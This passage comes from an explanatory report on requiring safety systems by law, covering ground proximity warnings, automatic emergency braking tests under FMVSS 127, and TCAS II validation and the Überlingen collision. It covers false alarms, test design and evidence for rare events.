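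Early units used a radar altimeter to measure the distance to the ground directly below and calculated how fast it was changing. They could detect gently rising ground but not a cliff ahead. They also gave the same spoken warning, "pull up", for four dangers: descending too fast, rising ground, sinking after take-off and flying too low.

Unwanted warnings were common. In 1981 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported Boeing's finding that they had at one stage occurred in one in ten approaches. Some came from training exercises in which pilots deliberately flew outside the limits the system expected. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-19 and -20*, crews got used to checking their instruments before reacting. Pilots normally respond to a critical warning in one to four seconds, but flight recorders showed that they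 took five to 15 seconds or longer to respond to this one.

The delay made sense for each pilot. Suppose that an aircraft is in danger of hitting the ground on one approach in 100,000. With false activations on one approach in ten, crews would hear 10,000 false warnings for every genuine one. Most warnings also came while air traffic controllers were guiding the aircraft by radar, which gave pilots another reason to think they were safe.

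But a few seconds could decide whether an aircraft hit the ground. In May 1978 a Boeing 727 was descending towards Pensacola, Florida, when the warning sounded. The captain kept descending, and the flight engineer misheard an order and switched the system off after nine seconds. The aircraft hit the water and three passengers drowned. In April 1980 the crew of another 727 had five seconds' warning before a ridge on Tenerife. They increased power and reversed their turn but did not climb. The NTSB concluded that an immediate climb would have cleared the ridge.

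The airlines' instructions contributed. The NTSB examined the procedures of 12 airlines. Eight told crews to pull up at once, and only five of those eight explained how. One airline allowed pilots to ignore the warning if they could easily see that it was false.

Even so, the system probably saved many lives. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) describes a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft flying into the ground after GPWS was introduced, though pilots often denounced it for its false alarms. Porter and Loomis searched more than 23,000 confidential safety reports and found 18 serious incidents in which GPWS, or a similar alarm on controllers' radar, first alerted anyone to the danger. In six of them it was apparently the only warning. The two alarms spread at around the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The reports were voluntary, so they cannot be used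 to calculate a rate, but they show that an unreliable warning can be far better than none.

Manufacturers soon improved the equipment. Newer units announced the reason for a warning, such as "sink rate" or "terrain", and used the aircraft's speed to warn earlier. By 1981 the NTSB believed that better designs had "virtually eliminated" nuisance warnings. But the FAA's minimum standard, issued in May 1976, stayed the same for more than 15 years, and many aircraft still carried equipment that only just met it. In 1979 the NTSB asked for a rule requiring units to state the reason for each warning. The FAA replied in 1987 that the existing rules were adequate if crews followed proper procedures.

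In February 1989 a Boeing 707 with an early ground proximity warning unit flew into a ridge in the Azores, killing all 144 people on board. The crew heard "pull up" six and a half seconds before impact but apparently did not react at once. The plane would have cleared the ridge if it had been about 100 feet higher. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-92-39 through -44* (1992), a modern unit could have warned the crew up to 28 seconds before impact.

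From the late 1990s, enhanced versions compared the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain, so they could detect a mountain ahead. FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* reports that the British aviation regulator, studying data from 2005 and 2006, still found seven false or nuisance warnings for every genuine one. The systems may still have improved greatly since the 1970s, because when real danger is rare, even a system that seldom gives a false warning can give more false warnings than true ones.

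### Questions to ask before requiring a system

Whether a system is ready to be required depends partly on how much field evidence exists and whether it concerns the version that the law will require. A trial of a few hundred ordinary approaches would have exposed a false activation rate of one in ten. Benefits take much longer to measure because the accidents are rare. Millions of cars supplied field evidence on AEB, but the 2016 voluntary pledge covered only low speeds, and most deaths happen above 25 mph. NHTSA relied largely on track tests for the higher speeds in FMVSS 127. The agency called AEB ready for a mandate but gave manufacturers five years because the technology needed "more time" to mature. A long lead time is a reasonable answer to incomplete evidence if someone checks progress before the deadline.

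The regulator needs to know how often the system activates falsely and how people respond. The rate per trip or per approach shows how often the system will bother its users, and the number of false activations for each genuine one shows how much reason they have to believe it. For a warning system, the regulator also needs to know how quickly users respond after months of false activations, since a crew in a short trial may still trust every warning. When the system acts by itself, as AEB does, a false activation can cause harm directly. NHTSA's table of benefits for FMVSS 127 has no line for crashes caused this way. A drafter should ask for one, even if the number turns out to be small.

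Evidence is more useful when the organisations that produced it resemble those that will have to comply. Airlines that trained their crews to climb at once when a warning sounded would have got more from GPWS than those with vague instructions. Makers of low-slung sports cars told NHTSA that a radar mounted close to the road was more likely to produce false activations, so results from family cars may not apply to theirs. Freight trains accounted for 88% of the distance that trains ran in the United States between 2002 and 2006, while in Britain 89% was passenger traffic, so an American freight railway would learn only a limited amount from a trial on British commuter trains.

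## Writing a test that manufacturers must pass: automatic emergency braking

A law that requires a safety system needs a definition precise enough for a company to tell whether its product complies. For automatic emergency braking (AEB), Congress left that definition to NHTSA. The 2021 Act requires only that a car warn its driver when a collision is imminent and brake if the driver does not. NHTSA's standard, FMVSS 127, prohibits the car from touching the test target, and most of the dispute over the standard is about what that rule requires at high speed.

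### From sensor to brake

An AEB system scans the road with a camera, a radar or both. The camera is better at identifying an object, while the radar measures its distance and closing speed directly. Many times a second, software groups these readings into objects and tracks each one, which helps it to discard stray reflections and estimate where the object is heading. It also predicts the path of its own car. If the two paths meet, it estimates how long remains, much as TCAS II does for aircraft:

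*Time to collision = distance to the object ÷ closing speed*

At 50 mph (80 km/h), a car reaches a stopped lorry 45 m ahead in about two seconds. An automatic emergency braking system first warns the driver with sound and light. If the driver does nothing, it applies the brakes, and if the driver brakes too gently, it increases the braking force.

The formula is misleading when two cars travel at the same speed, because the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, however small the gap. If the car in front brakes hard, the calculated time can drop sharply within a second, so a good system also estimates how fast that car is slowing down.

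Stationary objects are difficult for a different reason. Road signs, bridges and metal plates reflect radar and approach at the same speed as a stopped car. If the software ignores all stationary reflections to avoid braking for bridges, it will also miss the stopped car.

### The tests in FMVSS 127

eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* mostly gives test speeds as ranges. Testers may choose any speed within a range, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to a few known tests. The targets are a dummy car and mannequins. In the table, g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared.

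| Target | Speed of the car under test | Light | Does a robot also press the brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 6–50 mph | Day | No |
| Stopped vehicle | 43–62 mph | Day | Yes |
| Vehicle moving at 12 mph | 25–50 mph | Day | No |
| Vehicle moving at 12 mph | 43–62 mph | Day | Yes |
| Vehicle 12–40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 31 or 50 mph | Day | Tested both ways |
| Adult crossing from the right at 3 mph | 6–37 mph | Day and dark | No |
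| Adult crossing from the left at 5 mph | 6–37 mph | Day | No |
| Child walking out from behind parked cars | 6–31 mph | Day | No |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 6–34 mph | Day and dark | No |
| Adult walking away along the car's path | 6–40 mph | Day and dark | No |

In every test above 50 mph, a robot presses the brake pedal about one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g without help from AEB. AEB must then supply the rest of the braking needed to avoid a crash. No test checks whether a car at 60 mph would stop if the driver did nothing. Short descriptions of the standard usually mention crash avoidance at 62 mph but leave out the robot's braking.

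The dark tests take place at no more than 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. Testers run them once with the headlamps dipped and once on full beam. NHTSA included them because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

Two further tests check for false activations. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches. The plate reflects radar strongly but poses no danger. In the other, the car drives at the same speed between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g of braking to what the driver applies.

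Separately from the tests, AEB must "operate" from 6 mph up to the limits of 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians.

### How early the car has to brake

A car that travels at speed *v* and slows at a constant rate *a* needs this distance to stop:

*Stopping distance = v² ÷ 2a*

Dividing the distance by *v* gives the time to collision at which braking must begin, *v ÷ 2a*. The table assumes a stationary obstacle and braking at 0.9 g, which is close to the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road.

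| Speed | Stopping distance | Latest time to collision at which braking can start |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7 m | 0.6 seconds |
| 50 mph | 28 m | 1.3 seconds |
| 62 mph | 44 m | 1.6 seconds |
| 90 mph | 92 m | 2.3 seconds |

Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so a real car has to start braking earlier, and it has to sound the warning earlier still. If a car at 62 mph did not brake until the robot pressed the pedal, it would have to sound the warning at least 2.6 seconds before the predicted impact.

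The hardest test in which the vehicle ahead brakes starts with both vehicles at 50 mph and 12 m apart, a gap of about half a second. If the lead vehicle immediately slows at 0.5 g, the car behind has about 1.5 seconds to detect this and begin braking at 0.9 g. In NHTSA's 2023 research, one car avoided a collision in all the other tests but hit the braking vehicle in three of five runs of this one, at about 3 mph or less.

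The test with a child behind parked cars allows less time. The mannequin takes about 1.6 seconds to move from the edge of the parked cars to the middle of the test car's path. At 31 mph the test car needs half that time to stop, which leaves about 0.8 seconds to detect the child, confirm the danger and build up brake pressure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, submitted a simulation in which one version of this test left only 0.35 seconds. NHTSA later corrected the layout, which had made the test harder for very narrow cars than the agency intended.

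### Why earlier braking means more false activations

The earlier AEB brakes, the more ways there still are for the collision to be avoided without it. A pedestrian may stop at the kerb, or the car in front may turn off the road. The driver may also be about to steer around the obstacle, which matters more as speed rises. Moving 2 m sideways at 0.5 g takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, ignoring the time needed to straighten up. The time needed for braking grows with speed and passes 0.9 seconds at about 35 mph. Below that speed, AEB can wait until the driver can no longer steer clear, but at higher speeds it has to brake while an alert driver might still be planning to change lanes.

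Distance also magnifies errors. If the system misjudges the direction of the car's path by one degree, the predicted path is off by 12 cm at a distance of 7 m but by 1.6 m at 92 m, nearly half the width of a lane. At that range, the system can mistake a parked car beside the road for one directly ahead.

An engineer can reduce false braking by making the system wait for more certainty, but the system will then miss more real collisions or brake too late. Better sensors and software can reduce both kinds of error, but they cost more.

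Toyota and Volkswagen made similar arguments when they petitioned NHTSA in 2024. Toyota wrote that no system can be designed to predict what the driver in front intends. Volkswagen added that pedestrians often change course to save themselves. NHTSA called the objections speculative because nobody had produced data on how many more false activations the standard would cause. Its own analysis assumed the rate of false activations would stay the same as in existing cars.

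The geometry suggests that the manufacturers are right about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show the size, and better equipment could cancel the effect out. NHTSA's assumption of no change was therefore possible but optimistic. The question matters more because FMVSS 127 allows an off switch only in police vehicles, although it permits AEB to shut down in a few situations, such as when the driver selects a towing mode.

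### No contact on any run

Toyota and Volkswagen also asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6 mph (10 km/h), partly to reduce false activations. NHTSA replied that even an impact at 5 mph or less gives a pedestrian a 75% chance of a minor injury. It estimated that the change would cause 2,192 more minor injuries and one more death a year among pedestrians.

The request would also have done little to reduce false activations. A car braking at 0.9 g travels less than half a metre as it slows from 6 mph to a stop. A car approaching at 62 mph could therefore delay braking by only about a sixtieth of a second if it were allowed to hit the target at 6 mph.

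Variation between runs is a more serious problem. According to the Alliance, differences in temperature and other surrounding conditions can change a car's stopping distance on the same track by 2.5 to 3 m or more. A car that needs 2.5 m more than the available distance to stop will hit the target at about 15 mph. To be sure of passing, a manufacturer has to make the car brake early enough for the worst permitted conditions, so it brakes earlier than necessary in all the others.

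Manufacturers therefore asked NHTSA to allow some failed runs, for example by requiring a vehicle to pass only five out of seven. They pointed out that FMVSS 135, the older standard for ordinary brakes, allows several attempts. NHTSA answered that it does so because a human test driver may need three or four stops to achieve the brakes' best performance, whereas a robot presses the pedal in the AEB tests.

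The choice between these rules makes a large difference. If runs are independent, a car with a 30% chance of hitting the target on each run would pass a five-out-of-seven test about 65% of the time. NHTSA had good reason to reject a rule that lenient, at least for pedestrians.

NHTSA's rule allows no failures but sets no limit on the number of runs. A car that fails one run in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs, so whether it complies could depend on how many runs the tester does. NHTSA said it would not use the test to wear cars out, but that does not fix the number of runs. A drafter could instead state the acceptable failure rate and the number of runs used to check it. The drawback is the cost of testing, since showing with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once in 100 runs takes about 300 runs without a failure.

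### What self-certification leaves to the manufacturer

A manufacturer must take reasonable care when it certifies that a car complies with FMVSS 127, but it decides how many test runs to make, how much margin to allow and when the car should start braking. If NHTSA later tests the car, it checks whether the car warned the driver and avoided the target but does not grade the timing.

No performance test covers speeds between 62 and 90 mph, so manufacturers have to rely on their own evidence. The Alliance asked NHTSA to define "operate" and "imminent", but NHTSA refused because it considered their plain meaning clear. It left the timing to manufacturers' discretion "so long as their determination is not clearly erroneous".

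The standard defines AEB as a system that brakes to "avoid or mitigate" a collision, so a car that slows from 90 to 70 mph before impact arguably meets the duty at 90 mph, even if it starts braking less than 92 m away. Under this reading, manufacturers would not have to make the most speculative predictions, but the duty would be hard to enforce against a company whose system barely brakes at motorway speed. A drafter who wants effective braking above the tested speeds could require a minimum reduction in speed, and accept simulation as evidence if track testing is too dangerous.

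NHTSA made a similar choice about faults. The car must detect malfunctions, including a sensor blocked by dirt or snow, and tell the driver. In 2024, carmakers asked for a procedure to test this, and the agency declined. Its proposal of November 2026 would add one.

### What a finite set of tests leaves out

Testers need repeatable conditions, so they run the tests on a dry, almost level track, with clean sensors and no rain or fog. The car drives in a straight line and never passes under a bridge, and every test with a vehicle ahead takes place in daylight. But by NHTSA's figures, 28% of fatal rear-end crashes happen when the weather is not clear, about 49% when it is not daylight, and about 40% on roads with speed limits above 60 mph.

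The tests also don't cover dusk or a street with ordinary lamps, because daylight tests need at least 2,000 lux and dark tests at most 0.2 lux. The only vehicle target is a dummy car, and the only pedestrian targets are single mannequins. Since 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, has also used a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets in its own ratings, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

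Gaps in a test matter less if a general duty covers them. But in the eCFR text of FMVSS 127, the duty for AEB to operate applies "under the conditions specified" for the tests, so the standard does not clearly require AEB to work in the rain. Most manufacturers will surely make it do so, since drivers expect it, but a drafter should not accidentally limit the legal duty to the test conditions.

The two false activation tests are even narrower. A car that passes the steel plate test can still brake unnecessarily for a bridge. NHTSA acknowledged that its two scenarios were not comprehensive. In the 2024 rule it discussed alternatives, such as having manufacturers document their development process or having cars store data, but it kept the track tests. For problems the tests don't cover, it relies on its power to make manufacturers recall vehicles with safety defects.

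The Alliance called this unfair because a company might have to recall a car for false activations caused by making it sensitive enough to pass. It compared the problem to early air bags, which injured people with the force that the original standard required. NHTSA replied that the standard had required the air bags to do what caused the injuries, whereas nothing in FMVSS 127 requires a car to brake for no reason. The distinction holds if a car can pass the tests without braking falsely more often, but the evidence so far does not settle whether it can.

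### Type approval under UN Regulation 152

UN Regulation 152, which the European Union and many other countries apply to cars and vans, requires less than FMVSS 127 at high speed but more checks before sale. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test equipment maker 4activeSystems, lists the main differences: FMVSS 127 covers higher speeds, forbids any contact and standardises the warning signals.

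The UN tests for cars go up to 60 km/h (37 mph) and allow some impact speed near the top of that range. At 37 mph, a car that brakes at 0.9 g can start braking 0.9 seconds before impact and still stop in time, which is much later than at 62 mph. The regulation also lets manufacturers repeat a failed run, within an overall limit on failures, and provide an off switch if the system comes back on when the driver next starts the car.

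For type approval, engineers working for the authority carry out or witness the tests. They also examine the manufacturer's documents on how the electronics work and what happens when they fail. They can then ask about conditions that no track test covers, such as a bridge or a blocked sensor. American self-certification has no equivalent step.

The value of the extra check in type approval depends on the engineers, who see a few cars on a few days and rely on the manufacturer for most of what they know. An approved design may also become harder to change. But type approval suits a system whose important failures are too varied for a short list of tests to cover. A country that prefers self-certification could get some of the same benefit by requiring manufacturers to keep a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and to hand it over on request.

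### The petitions, the lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance and several manufacturers petitioned NHTSA in June 2024, a month after it published FMVSS 127. In November NHTSA made small corrections to the standard but rejected the main requests. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive, according to Nelson Mullins.

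The Alliance sued in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., on 17 January 2025. Three days later a new administration took office and told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. NHTSA postponed its November corrections until 20 March. The government then asked the court to pause the case while the administration reviewed the standard, and the Alliance did not object. The case was still on hold in April 2026.

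The plan for a two-year delay was public by November 2025, when the law firm Sidley noted it in *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*. In March 2026 the government told the court it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers more time to meet the "challenging aspects" of the standard. The proposal, published on 24 November, would give small manufacturers until September 2032, a year longer than large ones.

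NHTSA based the delay on the poor preliminary results of 2025 models at high speed and in low light. Its administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency is also asking the public for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. In 2024 it rejected carmakers' concern about false activations partly because they had no such data.

The press release gives no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how far the cars fell short. Manufacturers also designed most 2025 models before they knew the final rule, so those cars are a weak guide to what the same companies could build by 2029. But cars improved quickly in IIHS tests at 43 mph, where the share that avoided a stopped vehicle on every run rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in 2024. Both findings can be true, because a car needs only about 21 m to stop from 43 mph, less than half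 the distance it needs from 62 mph.

Safety groups oppose the delay. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calls it unnecessary in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She points out that the industry already had more than five years, that about 90% of new cars have some form of AEB, and that the same government is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

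The 90% figure is weaker support than it appears. The voluntary pledge of 2016 only required a system to cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. IIHS reports that many current systems do much better, but a car can count towards the 90% and still be far from meeting FMVSS 127. The comparison with self-driving cars is stronger support, although those vehicles often carry sensors that would add a lot to the price of a family car.

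NHTSA estimates that the rule would prevent 362 deaths a year, so a two-year delay would also lead to about 720 more deaths, minus those that manufacturers prevent by improving their cars anyway.

The proposal would postpone the whole standard, although the reported problems concern high speed and low light. NHTSA could instead keep the 2029 deadline for the daylight tests at lower speeds and move only the harder tests to 2031, so that problems with the harder tests would not delay the rest. Its first draft, in 2023, phased in some of the pedestrian requirements over three and four years, but the final rule replaced the phases with one later date.

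## Validating a system against rare events: aircraft collision avoidance

The designers of TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that airliners must carry, relied heavily on simulation because airliners very rarely come close to colliding. When they do, the result depends on both aircraft, both crews and usually an air traffic controller. A carmaker can test automatic braking by driving at a dummy car hundreds of times, but the designers of TCAS II had no comparable test. A serious fault in its logic was discovered only after airlines were using it.

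### How TCAS II works

A TCAS II unit sends radio signals called interrogations about once a second, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. The delay in each reply gives the distance to the aircraft, and the reply usually contains its altitude. Airliners and many private aircraft already had transponders for ground radar, so TCAS II could detect most traffic as soon as an airline installed it. Designs from the late 1960s and early 1970s had needed the same equipment on both aircraft. They worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that they would raise too many unnecessary alarms around busy airports.

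From successive replies, the unit calculates the time to closest approach, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. It also calculates how soon the two aircraft will be at the same altitude:

*Time to same altitude = difference in altitude ÷ vertical closing speed*

TCAS II normally issues an advisory when both times fall below a threshold. As with automatic braking, the calculated time is misleading when the closing speed is low, so the system also reacts when the other aircraft is within a fixed distance. It applies a similar limit to the difference in altitude. In the FAA's figures, the thresholds increase with altitude.

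| Altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Fixed distance for a resolution advisory (nautical miles) | Vertical separation sought (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 seconds | None | None | None |
| 1,000 above ground to 2,350 | 25 seconds | 15 seconds | 0.20 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.35 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 seconds | 25 seconds | 0.55 | 350 |
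| 10,000–20,000 | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 0.80 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 seconds | 35 seconds | 1.10 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 | 48 seconds | 35 seconds | 1.10 | 700 |

Before it issues a resolution advisory, the unit projects what would happen if its own aircraft climbed and if it descended. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation otherwise. It then picks the mildest instruction that gives enough separation. The projection assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds, accelerates at a quarter of g and reaches a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. If the response time starts 35 seconds before closest approach, this moves the aircraft about 700 feet by then.

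If both aircraft have TCAS II, the first unit to identify a threat chooses a direction and sends the other unit a message that restricts it to the opposite direction. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number switches. The units keep recalculating and can strengthen an advisory to a climb or descent rate of 2,500 feet a minute, or issue a *reversal*, which changes a climb to a descent or vice versa.

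TCAS II has no information about what a pilot intends to do next, and this causes many false activations. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute and will level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. When it is 1,750 feet below, it would reach the other aircraft's altitude in 35 seconds at its current rate, so both crews may get a resolution advisory although nobody is in danger. The FAA advises pilots to climb and descend more slowly over the last 1,000 feet, but it reports that most do not. Some operators are reluctant to ask them to, because the autopilot's faster climb saves fuel.

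### From a US law to a worldwide duty

The US law of December 1987 covered foreign airliners in US airspace as well as American ones. In 1995 the members of Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, agreed to phase in a requirement in two steps. From January 2000 it applied to turbine-powered civil aeroplanes above 15,000 kg or with more than 30 passenger seats, and from January 2005 to those above 5,700 kg or with more than 19 seats. Airlines had trouble meeting the first date, and the last exemptions ran until September 2001.

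The 2003 worldwide requirement followed a 1996 collision near Delhi that killed 349 people. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) also required transponders that report altitude, because TCAS II cannot issue a resolution advisory without altitude data.

### Why flight trials could not prove that TCAS II was safe

Piedmont Airlines flew a TCAS II prototype for about 900 hours in 1982, with the displays hidden from the pilots. In 1987 it flew an improved version for about 1,200 hours and let the pilots follow the advisories. United Airlines then flew more than 2,000 hours with near-final equipment, and Northwest Airlines flew about 2,500. The people involved concluded almost unanimously that TCAS II was safe, effective and ready for wider use.

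These trials produced useful evidence on displays, training and unnecessary advisories, but almost none on collisions. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in a given number of hours is:

*Chance of no failure = e^(−failure rate × hours)*

This chance falls to 5% when the failure rate multiplied by the hours is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a target, a trial therefore needs:

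*Hours without a failure = 3 ÷ target failure rate*

The four trials total about 6,600 flight hours. Flying that long without a collision shows only that the rate was probably below one collision per 2,200 hours. At that rate, an airline with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could have about 136 collisions a year.

A trial would need 300 million hours without a collision to show that the collision rate is below one in 100 million hours. About 25,000 TCAS units were in use worldwide in 2011 (Rosenkrans, *Appreciating Value*, 2011). If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would take four years to reach 300 million hours. A single collision would raise the requirement to about 470 million hours, and a change to the software would make the earlier hours weaker evidence about the new version.

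Even a long record without collisions would be weak evidence of how well TCAS II works, because aircraft rarely need it. Short- and medium-haul aircraft now get a resolution advisory about once every 1,000 flight hours, and most of those aircraft would not have collided even without the advisory.

### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Engineers deal with this problem by simulating only the minutes in which two aircraft come close. They use radar recordings of real traffic to measure how often aircraft meet at each combination of speed, altitude, angle and rate of climb. From these frequencies they build an *encounter model*, a program that generates realistic encounters at random. They then simulate each encounter with and without the system.

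Actual collisions are too rare to count even here, so analysts count near collisions, usually defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They summarise the result as a risk ratio:

*Risk ratio = near collisions with the system ÷ near collisions without it*

Suppose a model generates a million encounters. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Encounters that end in a near collision without TCAS II | Encounters that end safely without TCAS II | Total |
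|---|---|---|---|
| Number of encounters | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Near collisions with TCAS II | 600 | 300 | 900 |

The risk ratio is 900 ÷ 10,000, or 0.09, so TCAS II removes 91% of the risk. In 600 encounters it fails to prevent a near collision, which contributes 0.06 to the ratio. In another 300, which contribute 0.03, it causes one, for example by sending an aircraft towards traffic it would otherwise have missed.

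A regulator should ask for both parts. As with automatic braking, a more sensitive system may prevent more collisions but also cause more. The people harmed are different too, since passengers in the 300 encounters would have been safe without the system. The FAA's safety study found that TCAS II would cause some near collisions, but the total would be less than 10% of the number without it.

The result depends heavily on how the simulated pilots behave. Suppose that in the example only one aircraft has TCAS II, and that one pilot in five ignores every advisory. The 600 near collisions not prevented become 2,480, because the pilots who ignore TCAS II get no protection from it. The 300 that TCAS II causes fall to 240. The risk ratio triples to 0.27, although the software is the same. Real pilots often depart from the assumed behaviour. Eurocontrol reported in 2017 that pilots followed the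 advisory inaccurately in about a quarter of cases.

Studies before the mandate also misjudged how TCAS II would affect other traffic. Radar data suggested that in 90% of cases an aircraft would need to move less than 300 feet vertically, so it seemed unlikely to enter another aircraft's airspace. In service, pilots often climbed or descended much further than that, which disrupted controllers' work. Version 7.0 was meant partly to correct this. Its standard came out in December 1997, eight years after the first.

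### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north from Italy to Brussels. A Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, in airspace controlled from Zurich. Both had TCAS II version 7.0, and both units worked as designed.

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the accident. One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic from two screens while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich without getting through. The Zurich controller was busy with a delayed Airbus on another frequency.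 A Swiss court later convicted four of the company's managers.

The times below are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

| Time | Seconds to collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic". The aircraft are 9.9 nautical miles apart. |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller begins to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet. Before the message ends, the instructor in the right-hand seat orders the descent. |
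| 21:34:56 | 36 | The Tupolev's crew hear "climb, climb" as their aircraft starts to descend. The Boeing's crew hear "descend, descend". |
| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend. |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb. The instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:02 | 30 | The pilot flying the Tupolev pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops getting steeper. |
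| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend, then wrongly tells the crew that the other aircraft is on their right. |
| 21:35:05 | 27 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the controls forward again. |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | The Boeing's crew hear "increase descent". |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio, but the controller does not hear it. |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | The Tupolev's crew hear "increase climb". Only the copilot comments on it. |
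| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people die. |

Accounts of the accident, including the official documents, differ by a few seconds. The appendices to the German report, published as *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, put the start of the Tupolev's descent at 21:34:54, two seconds before the resolution advisory to climb. The main report puts both at the same moment. In both versions, the instructor had already ordered the descent when the advisory came.

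The advisories came on time. The aircraft were closing at about 718 knots, so distances of 9.94 and 7.11 nautical miles correspond to 50 and 36 seconds, close to the thresholds of 48 and 35 seconds. Eurocontrol's simulations confirmed that the first pair of advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them.

The controller's order might also have worked on its own. Both aircraft descended because one crew obeyed the controller while the other obeyed its collision avoidance system. Each aircraft lost about 1,100 feet before the collision, so if either had stayed level, the other would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

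### Whom the pilots should have obeyed

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. Their flight manual described the controller's instructions as "the most important tool" for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument. Another page prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory, and a third listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation.

ICAO told pilots not to manoeuvre against an advisory, but in an annex that mostly contained technical specifications. Pilots were more likely to learn from ICAO's operating procedures, which left them free to use their "best judgement" and did not cover an order from a controller that contradicted an advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller's orders took priority. European aviation authorities told pilots to follow the advisory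 if it conflicted with a controller's order, but this guidance had no legal force for either aircraft.

The Tupolev crew's limited training and experience with TCAS II made the problem worse. Russia did not require the system on domestic flights, so the airline installed it only in aircraft that flew abroad. In the first half of 2002, the Tupolev's commander made 12 international flights with the system and the instructor made four. Neither had practised responding to an advisory in a simulator, whereas both of the Boeing's pilots had.

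The controller could not resolve the contradiction either. TCAS units did not send their advisories to his screen, so he depended on the crews to report them by radio, and the Boeing's crew could not get through until 23 seconds after the advisory. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds.

Three of the countries involved disputed parts of the findings. Russia argued that the Boeing's crew had heard the orders to the Tupolev on the same frequency and could have avoided the collision. But crews would undermine the coordination between the two units if they changed their response to an advisory because of something they overheard. Switzerland wanted the report to list the Tupolev's descent below its cleared altitude of 35,000 feet as a cause. It did so by only 110 feet, in the last few seconds. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, wanted more emphasis on the failings of the Swiss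 air traffic company's management. This objection seems the strongest, because better staffing would probably have prevented the conflict before TCAS II was needed.

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says before, during or after it. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that it is returning to its clearance.

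The rule has not stopped crews from following controllers instead of advisories. In 2011, near Fribourg in Switzerland, a business jet's crew followed an advisory to climb, but nine seconds later a controller told them to descend and they obeyed. The jet passed within about 100 feet of an Airbus. Some countries now send advisories to controllers' screens automatically. Airbus offers an autopilot that can fly the manoeuvre, which removes one chance for the crew to choose wrongly.

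A law requiring a machine that gives instructions should also state which instruction to follow when the machine's conflicts with another. The rule must bind everyone whose cooperation the machine needs, including foreign operators, and manuals and training must include it before the system enters service. The US mandate had been in full effect for more than eight years when the aircraft collided at Überlingen.

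### The slow route to version 7.1

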